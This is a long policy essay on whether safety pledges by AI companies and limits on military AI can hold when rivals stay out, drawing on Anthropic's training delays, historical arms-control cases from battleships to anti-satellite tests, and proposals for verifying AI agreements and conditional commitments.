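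Delaying the start of one training run shortens Anthropic's lead by much more than it delays dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated, using a forecasting model, that the median delay to those capabilities is only two or three days, a figure Lifland thought slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait matters more. If Anthropic applied it to every new model from now on, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because the wait slows the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

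Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence of what the delay cost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The news was also partly old, because Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it was delaying a new model's pretraining "for more than a month".

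Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders cannot check the delay. Only Anthropic knew the original start date, and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The waiting period exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities research. Tech Trenches still believes that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That useful check came from securities law rather than from a safety pledge.

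Outsiders can more easily see whether a company releases a product. In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic was holding back a strong model in the same month it withdrew its promise to pause. Both actions are consistent with a company wanting to decide case by case.

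It is unclear whether that discretion produces enough restraint. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for withdrawing the pledge and spending heavily on faster AI research. Amodei answered with a list of the company's costly choices, including strict biological filters.

### Companies and states compared

Companies and states face similar temptations in different surroundings.

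| | AI companies | States with military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rivals | About a dozen with safety frameworks, fewer at the frontier | Two leading states and many weaker ones |
| Government above them | Yes, and it can bind all its domestic companies at once | None |
| Visibility of conduct | Products are public, but training is mostly hidden; some outside evaluators have access | Mostly secret, with no inspections under the REAIM texts |
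| Cost of restraint | Lost revenue and a smaller lead | Possibly defeat in war |
| Legal bar to cooperation | Antitrust law | None, since states are free to make agreements |

Fear of rivals can quickly undo a promise, and this should hold for states too, probably more strongly. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any competitor had taken advantage of it, and the worst it risked was losing its place in a commercial race. A defence ministry that expects its adversary to cheat has more at stake and less information.

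A company's withdrawal of a safety promise is weak evidence about its conduct. Anthropic's largest reported delays, of Mythos and of the next pretraining run, both came when its policy no longer required a pause. A state's absence from REAIM's lists is similarly weak evidence about what that state does. Companies' scores on the White House commitments suggest that a promise still in force is weak evidence too.

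States could copy OpenAI's clause on competitors with few changes. A government could promise to loosen a rule only after confirming that an adversary had loosened its own, to announce the change, and to remain stricter than that adversary. The last condition would be the hardest to accept, especially for rules on human approval of strikes.

Embedded evaluators would be much harder to transfer to military AI. METR could work inside Anthropic because the company invited it and a contract protected the company's secrets, and Anthropic still withheld most of the key evidence from the public. No rival army has a neutral body it trusts that much, and a leak would endanger more than a commercial advantage. Allies could perhaps examine one another's systems, but the states whose conduct worries them are outside the alliance.

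The remedy that Amodei now favours transfers least well to states, because the Netherlands has no legislature it can ask to bind the United States and China. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next, and to let the government block dangerous models. Such a law would remove most of the disadvantage that a careful company faces against domestic rivals. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with each other.

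An American law can relieve the competitive pressure among American companies, but how strict it can reasonably be would still depend on what China does. Amodei rejects a full halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

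## When have limits on weapons survived without the great powers?

No legislature can bind rival states the way it can bind rival companies. When states have agreed to limit a weapon, at least one strong state has usually stayed out, withdrawn or cheated. Some of those limits then collapsed, but others lasted for decades.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the difference to whether states want a limit and whether they can achieve one. States want a limit more when the weapon has little military value and when they think it is cruel, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely. A limit is easier to achieve when the rule is clear, armies are able to obey it, rivals can check on each other and only a few states need to agree.

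In this account, a limit's legal status matters little. States hold back mainly because they expect rivals to respond to a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If that held in peacetime too, no limit should last long after a great power abandons it.

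### Battleships, 1922 to 1939

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was legally binding. It let Britain and the United States each keep five tons of battleships and battlecruisers for every three that Japan kept, and France and Italy could keep even less. According to a U.S. Navy history, most of the parties scrapped many ships, which saved them money. They also turned some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, so part of the competition moved to another type of ship.

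Many Japanese officers thought the ratio made Japan permanently inferior. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the London conference that was negotiating a replacement. The old limits expired at the end of that year.

Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty without Japan in March 1936. They dropped the ratios but limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, and they promised to tell one another what they were building. Because they expected Japan to stay out, they also agreed on how to loosen the limits. If Japan had not accepted 14-inch guns by April 1937, the maximum would rise to 16 inches. Article 25, the "escalator clause", let a party exceed the other limits if an outsider built ships that broke them, but the party first had to notify and consult its partners.

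A 1930 London treaty on smaller warships already had a similar clause, which Britain invoked to keep extra destroyers. Japan then invoked it to keep 15,000 tons of over-age submarines, according to the New Zealand press report *Naval Freedom* (Papers Past).

British diplomats worried that such clauses could destroy the treaties they were meant to protect. In 1937 they planned to urge Tokyo to do nothing that would make other powers invoke the clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to records published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Japan refused the 14-inch gun limit, and the maximum rose to 16 inches.

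The tonnage limit lasted one more year. Japan would not reveal what it was building, and rumours spread of ships far above 35,000 tons. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1938), admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such ships. He wanted to invoke the clause anyway, because Japan's refusal to give information affected American security. In a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's silence left no alternative but to believe the reports. He wanted no upper limit, and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

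On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, and Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain. According to Hansard (1938), the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three countries could agree on. He added that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and that he hoped other European navies would do the same. France had shown even less interest in bigger ships. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that in April the French government intended to stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit.

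The American suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. Yet in April 1938 Japanese naval circles complained that the American decision would force Japan to build bigger ships. Germany was cheating too, declaring the Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it displaced more than 41,000.

The escalator clause worked to some extent. Three navies that could have abandoned the limit instead consulted and together raised it by 29 percent, and two of them wanted to stay below the new limit. But the clause gave them no way to bring Japan back, and the outbreak of war in September 1939 ended the system. Hull complained about Japan's secrecy, so the 35,000-ton limit might have lasted longer if Japan had stayed out of the treaty but let others see its shipyards.

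### Biological weapons since 1969

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. The United States had been making them since the Second World War, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It is legally binding but has no inspections.

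The Soviet Union, along with Britain and the United States, held the treaty's official documents, but it breached the treaty on a huge scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons behind a civilian front. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

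The American government publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 and throughout the decade accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention. It spent more on defences such as vaccines, but it did not go back to making the weapons. Proof came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992.

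The United States abandoned a limit on battleships in 1938 on unproven suspicion, yet it did not resume biological weapons in the 1980s, when its suspicions were much better founded. The main difference is how much restraint would have weakened it militarily. A navy with 35,000-ton ships could lose a battle to one with 60,000-ton ships. But the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and germs are poor weapons for a strong army. They act slowly, the wind can carry them anywhere, and they are cheap enough for much weaker states to copy. The United States was therefore better off without the biological weapons Nixon gave up, provided that few other states had them.

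The case is limited as evidence because American officials did not know how large the Soviet programme was until the Cold War was nearly over. Nobody knows what they would have done with full proof in 1975.

The lack of inspections also did harm on the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. He changed his mind after visiting the American sites in December 1991 and finding them abandoned or converted. The Soviet leadership had other reasons to want the weapons and found the belief convenient. Still, the American renunciation did little to reassure Soviet scientists, who had no way to check it.

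### Landmines and Russia's neighbours

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, bans making, using, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The campaigners and middle powers behind the treaty went ahead without them, much as REAIM's hosts did in 2026, but the treaty is binding. It had 166 parties by December 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

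The Mine Ban Treaty had large effects even though the great powers stayed out. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Even the United States, which has not joined, stopped exporting them in 1992 and has scarcely used them since the Gulf War of 1991, though it agreed to supply some to Ukraine in 2024.

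Most states that joined the mine ban treaty had no plans to lay mines, so they gave up little. Russia's neighbours gave up more, yet they joined while Russia stayed out. Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia acceded in 2004, Latvia and Ukraine followed in 2005, and Finland and Poland completed the process in 2012 (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). All of these governments knew that Russia had not joined, so its absence alone cannot explain why five of them later left.

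Russia's neighbours saw it as a greater danger after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on a very large scale. Liang adds that the United States had recently suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO allies. Poland and the Baltic states wanted every available tool to deter or stop a Russian attack, according to Stohl's *Undermining a landmark landmine convention*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The Baltic states left on 27 December, and MAG, a British mine-clearing charity, expected Finland and Poland to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

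In the terms of the five-state example, the share of capability held by unrestrained states barely changed, since Russia had never joined. The exposure cost rose, because a minefield is much more useful to a state that expects tanks and infantry at its border. That increase is enough to push a state past its exit threshold even if no other state defects.

The treaty's exit rules probably hastened the decision. A party must give six months' notice, and its withdrawal does not take effect if it is at war when the six months end. A government that thinks it might need mines therefore has to give notice at least six months before an attack. Ukraine, which was still a party when it was attacked, argues that it can suspend some of its obligations while it is fighting. The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by campaigners, disputes this. A United Nations summary of the 2025 edition mentions signs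 of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025.

Some critics doubt that the mines add much. A commentary on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, argues that the departing governments mainly wanted to show they would do everything possible for defence, and that the mines might hurt their own citizens more than an enemy. Civilians made up 85 percent of recorded landmine casualties in 2023, but most of those casualties came from wars and old minefields where nobody recorded or fenced off the mines, so the figure is a poor guide to the harm from mines that Finnish engineers would lay along a marked border. Governments also act on the danger they perceive, whether or not critics agree about its size.

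The five states withdrawing from the treaty all border Russia. Norway, which also does, decided in 2025 to remain a party, and at least 22 parties expressed concern about the withdrawals or opposed them. About 160 states remain in the treaty, but the departures may encourage other withdrawals. Lithuania had already left the 2008 convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so, and Poland's prime minister said his country was considering the same step.

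### Nuclear test explosions

The great powers' halt to nuclear testing depends on voluntary commitments. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty dates from 1996 but cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Almost all other states support the treaty, and Tonga became its 179th party in July 2026.

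The halt in nuclear testing nevertheless changed behaviour more than most binding treaties do. States conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in September 1992.

Some strong states tested nuclear weapons early in the moratoriums, and the others did not follow. When President Bill Clinton extended the American moratorium in July 1993, he warned that he would seek permission to resume testing if another country tested. China tested that October and continued until July 1996. France ended its moratorium and exploded six devices in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. The United States, Russia and Britain kept their moratoriums through these tests, and also after India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and after each of North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017.

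These powers could wait because they had already tested so much. The United States has conducted 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union and Russia 715, compared with 45 for China (Lendon 2026, *Good news*). American laboratories can check old warheads with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. A general halt therefore preserves the American lead in data, and a single test by a rival does not put New York in any more danger. China, which has the least data of the three, would gain more from a return to testing.

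On those grounds the United States should be the last state to want to resume testing, but in October 2025 President Trump said it would test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing secretly. Both deny it. On 5 November President Putin ordered his military to begin preparations. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia would test only if the United States did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). Each government now says its restraint depends on the other's, but they disagree about whether that condition is still met.

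The dispute concerns explosions too small or too well hidden for outsiders to identify with confidence. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, says that its monitoring network can detect even relatively small explosions anywhere, but a state can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. NNSA (2026), the American agency in charge of nuclear warheads, announced on 30 September that it had exploded conventional charges underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with allegations that China tests in this way. The American government could have treated its suspicion as a licence to test, as Hull treated his suspicion of Japan, but so far it has spent money on improving detection instead.

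No state appears to have exploded a nuclear device in 2026. On 14 January the world set a record for the longest period without a test, and by early December the lull had lasted more than nine years. The lull is less secure than its length suggests. In October Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date and no plan for arms control talks.

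A state can respond to a rival's absence from a treaty on paper without changing what it does. In 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to match the status of the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, but it did not conduct a nuclear test. Floyd has suggested reversing the process by having China, Russia and the United States ratify together, the kind of simultaneous return that the cascade example supports.

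### Missiles that destroy satellites

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, the sea or the air. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the seven people on the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile. The American promise is voluntary, and none of the other three has joined it.

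Many states without the missiles pledged not to conduct destructive tests of them. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counts 37 pledges by October 2023, including those of the United States, Canada and the members of the European Union. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* later counted 37 in addition to the American one. In December 2022 the United States also won a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution in support, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

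The gap between 155 votes and 37 pledges is partly due to the effort of assessing a pledge. Some developing countries told Sooi that they lacked the legal and technical expertise to judge what a pledge would commit them to. Opponents complained that the resolution was too narrow, that a binding treaty should come first, or that the United States had done its own testing and now wanted to stop others.

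The United States seems to have given up little by pledging not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the country depends on satellites more than any other, that it had not planned to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile since the Cold War, and that the pledge's wording still permits tests against simulated targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests are of little use to any state. Satellites follow predictable paths, so a country that can intercept missiles already knows that it can hit a satellite. The debris also endangers the tester's own satellites along with everyone else's.

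Nobody could hide a breach of the US pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests, because trackers in several countries can see both the launch and the wreckage. The State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Anti-satellite tests up to 2021 produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, 2,773 of which were still in orbit in 2026, according to Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026).

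Since April 2022 no state appears to have destroyed a satellite in this way, including the three that refused to make the pledge. That is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect, because such tests were always rare. China has done it once, in 2007, and India once, in 2019, so four years without a test would not be unusual even if there were no pledge.

The pledge has weakened politically. In July 2026 the United States gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space but left out its own promise, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. Congress has never made the promise law, so any president can drop it. Congress did pass a conditional ban in 1985, which barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them. A year later President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

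Meanwhile the competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. In September the air force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, according to WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026). Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) describes a new phase of rivalry between the two countries in space. The United States can test a weapon that jams a satellite, or that approaches it from a neighbouring orbit, without breaching its pledge. Navies made the same kind of shift in the 1920s, when those short of battleship tonnage built carriers.

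### What separated survival from collapse

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| | Battleships | Biological weapons | Landmines | Nuclear tests | Satellite tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding since 1975 | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Defection by strong states | Japan withdrew, Germany breached | Soviet Union breached in secret | US, Russia and China stayed out | China and France tested until 1996 | Russia, China and India stayed out |
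| Military value of what states gave up | High | Low for nuclear powers | Low for most, higher near Russia | Low for states with much test data | Low |
| Visibility of cheating | Partial | Very poor | Good for use, poor for stocks | Good, except for very small tests | Excellent |
| Stigma | Weak | Strong | Strong | Fairly strong | Growing |
| Closeness of the threat | Rivals rearming | Distant, with nuclear deterrence | Invasion next door for a few states | Distant | Distant |
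| What the others did | Loosened the limit twice in two years | Kept it | Mostly kept it, five left | Kept it | Kept it, and more joined |

The military value of the weapons fits the outcomes best. The one limit that collapsed was on the most important warship of its day, and the others covered things that most of their parties could do without. The mine withdrawals fit as well, because mines had become more useful to the states that left. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since they think governments mostly promise what requires little sacrifice from them.

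It would be circular to conclude that a weapon was never worth much because states have gone fifty years without it. Before 1997, many armies considered landmines useful, and the United States refused to join the treaty banning them largely because it wanted them for the defence of South Korea. Campaigners and the sight of maimed civilians persuaded many governments to give up a weapon that still worked. Stigma therefore had an effect that low value can't explain, though it did not keep the five states that felt most threatened in the treaty.

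Being able to see cheating matters less in these cases than it does in the repeated game. Cheating was hardest to see with biological weapons, and the American limit survived even though the Soviet Union cheated. Visibility seems to matter most when the weapon is valuable, since Japan's secrecy in 1938 alarmed Washington only because a giant battleship would have been dangerous.

Legal force made no consistent difference either, as Lamberth and Scharre would predict. The most successful voluntary halt, on nuclear testing, has lasted many years longer than the binding naval treaties did. A leading state's absence does not by itself determine whether a limit survives. A strong state defected in all five cases, but in four of them most other states kept to the limit.

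These five cases were hand-picked, so four survivals out of five don't imply a survival rate of 80 percent. The cases are well known partly because the limits lasted long enough for people to write about them. The sample leaves out negotiations that failed before anyone promised anything, and the many rules that broke down within weeks of a war's outbreak. Russia or the Soviet Union plays a major part in four of the five, so the cases aren't independent. The halts to nuclear and anti-satellite tests might also look different in a few years.

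### Which conditions does military AI meet?

Military AI as a whole meets few of the conditions that Lamberth and Scharre set out. Many armed forces think it could change the character of war, so they are reluctant to give it up, though they often spend less on it than their talk suggests. Stigma is also limited. Campaigners and a large majority at the UN oppose autonomous weapons, but they have nothing yet comparable to the photographs of children who lost legs to mines.

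Clarity is a bigger problem. A ban on all poison gas is easy to understand, but a ban on AI would be about as vague as a ban on industry would have been in 1900. Complete bans have also worked better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. The REAIM texts contain only conditional rules, such as human involvement that varies with the context.

Compliance could fail by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German crews got lost and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon ended. An autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target could cause the same sequence, and the victims would have little reason to believe it was a software error.

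Military AI most clearly fails the condition that compliance can be checked. A weapon with advanced software can look identical to one without it, and an army could install a forbidden version an hour after the inspectors left. Many states would also have to agree, and their number is growing because software spreads more easily than enrichment plants or battleships.

Lamberth and Scharre observe that states find it easier to ban weapons their armies do not yet depend on, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. That advantage is disappearing for military AI, because Ukraine and Russia already depend on drones that can find their own way to a target.

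Specific promises about AI have better prospects than general limits on it. A promise to test one's own software resembles the satellite pledge, because a careful army gives up little by making it and benefits from keeping it. Rivals can't see whether an army keeps the promise, but they have little to fear if it doesn't.

Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is closest to the biological case. Lamberth and Scharre think that an adversary probably could not observe a breach, since the software would be deep inside a command system. But leaders have little to gain from handing that decision to a machine, and the possible result is horrible enough that doing so would easily be stigmatized. Judging by these cases, a promise to keep human control is one of the most likely to survive a rival's absence, but the states in A Coruña left it out.

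A requirement that a person approve each strike has the worst prospects. Like the battleship limit, it could decide who wins a battle, and outsiders can't verify it. As with landmines, states that expect to fight soon are the most likely to give it up first, and they may not wait for proof that an enemy has done the same. Washington acted in 1938 because a rival refused to answer questions, and no army today answers questions about how its targeting software works.

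## Can checks and conditional promises hold without the leading states?

In 1938 Washington loosened the battleship limit because of a suspicion it could not confirm. If armies could check one another's AI, they would have less reason to act on such suspicions, and governments could make their restraint depend on what their rivals were actually doing. But software is much harder to check than a shipyard, and the most detailed checks researchers have worked out are for data centres rather than drones.

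### Why software is hard to check

Suppose several states promise that a person will approve every drone strike. An inspector trying to verify that promise would learn little from taking a drone apart, because the same aircraft can fly with or without that rule. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Depending on the mission, it may wait for a person's authorisation or attack by itself. The army can also change the code as soon as the inspectors leave.

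The INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

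Inspection also reveals secrets. Anyone who can examine targeting software closely enough to confirm that it waits for human approval can probably also work out what it fails to recognise, and an enemy could use that knowledge to paint its tanks so the software misses them.

### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a model around this problem. One state could arm in secret, and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Leaving out a small discount for waiting, the first state keeps its promise if

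[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two states save by having a deal. The cheater's rival can offer these savings as a reward and later withdraw them. G is the value of the new weapon to the cheater, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

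This example uses invented values of 10 for S, 30 for G and 1 for k. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the promise holds when the rival has at least an 11 percent chance of detecting the effort. If the chance of success is 25 percent, as might be true of software, the rival needs a 53 percent chance of detecting it. If the weapon is also worth less, with G at 12, the promise holds even if the rival can detect nothing. This fits the history of biological weapons, where the United States kept its promise without being able to see what the Soviet Union was doing.

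The model assumes that a successful cheater reveals its new weapon at once to gain bargaining power. An army that relies on surprise might keep better targeting software secret until a war, so the model probably understates how much checking military AI would need.

A deal must also be safe for the state that opens itself to inspection. If inspectors would learn so much that their own government would rather attack or arm than keep the deal, the inspected state will refuse them. When catching a cheat requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, rivals could always agree on some level of inspection, however tempting cheating was.

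Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

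Britain had its own reason to resist inspection in the early 1930s. Its navy minister worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop believing in British protection. Coe and Vaynman argue that states could limit large warships in those years because spies could watch the shipyards. This somewhat overstates what spies could learn, given how little Washington knew about the Yamato in early 1938.

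In the INF negotiations, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The negotiators settled on a narrower arrangement that included a sensor at one missile factory. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

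Military AI is hard to inspect because it changes quickly, resembles civilian software and sits on bases full of other secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that states face a dilemma with nearly all technology because they want to restrain military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. A government can let inspectors into a missile factory more easily than into every company that writes image-recognition software.

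### What armies could check now

An army takes less risk by opening the procedures around a weapon to checks than by opening the weapon itself. REAIM's Pathways already invites states to keep most of the records that such checks would need.

| Record | What it could show | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | That the army tested each version before fielding it | The conditions in which the system fails |
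| Training | That operators completed a course before using the system | Little, apart from how many operators there are |
| Incident reports | Which failures occurred and what the army changed afterwards | Weak points, and civilian deaths that a government would rather hide |
| Strike logs | Whether a person approved each strike, and how quickly | Tactics, locations and the quality of the sensors |

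Some of these secrets can be kept while outsiders check the facts that matter. A trusted outsider could confirm that a test took place on a certain date without seeing the score, much as the factory sensor did with missiles. An army could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's strike log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and release the log itself only if a strike went wrong. This would expose later tampering but not a log that was false from the start. A log also can't show whether an officer who approved a strike in two seconds thought about it.

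Lamberth and Scharre propose ways to check compliance without reading the software. States could restrict features that outsiders can observe, for instance by banning all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones. They could agree on how unmanned ships should behave near other vessels, whatever code the ships run. Devices on a weapon could alert inspectors whenever its software changed, although a routine update just before a conflict might then look like a breach. None of these measures would help with AI inside a nuclear command system.

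The most detailed proposals cover a different problem, that of checking projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on such projects. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. The technical layers still need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat.

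These checks might show that a state had trained a powerful new model, but not what one of its drones does over a battlefield, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Checks that rely on people carry over better to battlefield use. A soldier who knows that his unit skips the approval step can report it, but his government may punish him, and Baker and colleagues concede that the method's effectiveness depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers powerful new weapons in general and not targeting software, estimates that inspections of military production sites could be feasible within two to four years, with political will and the loss of secrecy as the main obstacles.

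Middle powers could develop some of these checks without waiting for the United States or China. In 1976, twenty years before the nuclear test ban treaty, an international group of seismologists formed on a Swedish proposal to work out how to detect underground explosions. Today's monitoring network grew partly out of their work. Allies could similarly try out checks on each other's AI, since a leak to an ally would do less harm, and have tested methods ready if the leading states became interested.

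Checks also depend on someone being willing to act on the breaches they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to overlook an opponent's breaches to protect an agreement, while continuing to observe the agreement itself. The weak American response to Japanese cheating in the 1920s supports this, but the decision of 1938 does not.

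### Promises that depend on others

Where checks are poor, a state can still limit its losses from trusting the wrong rival by making a conditional commitment, which binds only while specified other states keep a comparable one.

The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on land war contained what lawyers call a general participation clause. Under the 1899 version, the rules stopped binding anyone in a war once a state outside the convention joined either side. Under the 1907 version, the rules applied only if every state in the war was a party to the convention.

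This nearly eliminated the exposure cost, because no army had to obey the rules while an enemy was free to ignore them. It also released the parties from their promises to each other. Serbia and Montenegro had signed the 1907 convention but not ratified it, so on a strict reading it did not bind Germany and France towards each other in the First World War. The practical damage is hard to measure, since the 1899 convention still covered many of the same states and governments kept accusing each other of breaking the rules. In the five-state example, E holds only 8 percent of total capability and can leave without causing any other exits, but under a general participation clause its exit would release all four of the others.

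The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union attached conditions before ratifying it. These conditions were narrower than the Hague clause. Each government would be bound only towards other parties to the protocol, and if an enemy or that enemy's allies used gas, the government would be released from the ban only towards that enemy.

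If the five states made promises of this kind, A's exit would free the others only from their promises to A. They would still owe restraint to one another, and since each could answer A in kind, A's exit would no longer be a reason to break those other promises. The wording about allies brings back some of the danger, because one state's breach frees its enemies from their promises to its whole alliance.

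The Second World War offers some support for the narrow design. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the protocol, but President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 that America would use gas only if its enemies did so first. Armies with large stocks of gas did not use it on Europe's battlefields. Japan did use it against China, as Italy had against Ethiopia a few years earlier. Neither victim could respond in kind, and a threat of retaliation protects only countries that can carry it out. Fear of retaliation was probably not the only reason for restraint in Europe, since gas was also awkward to use and slowed an advancing army.

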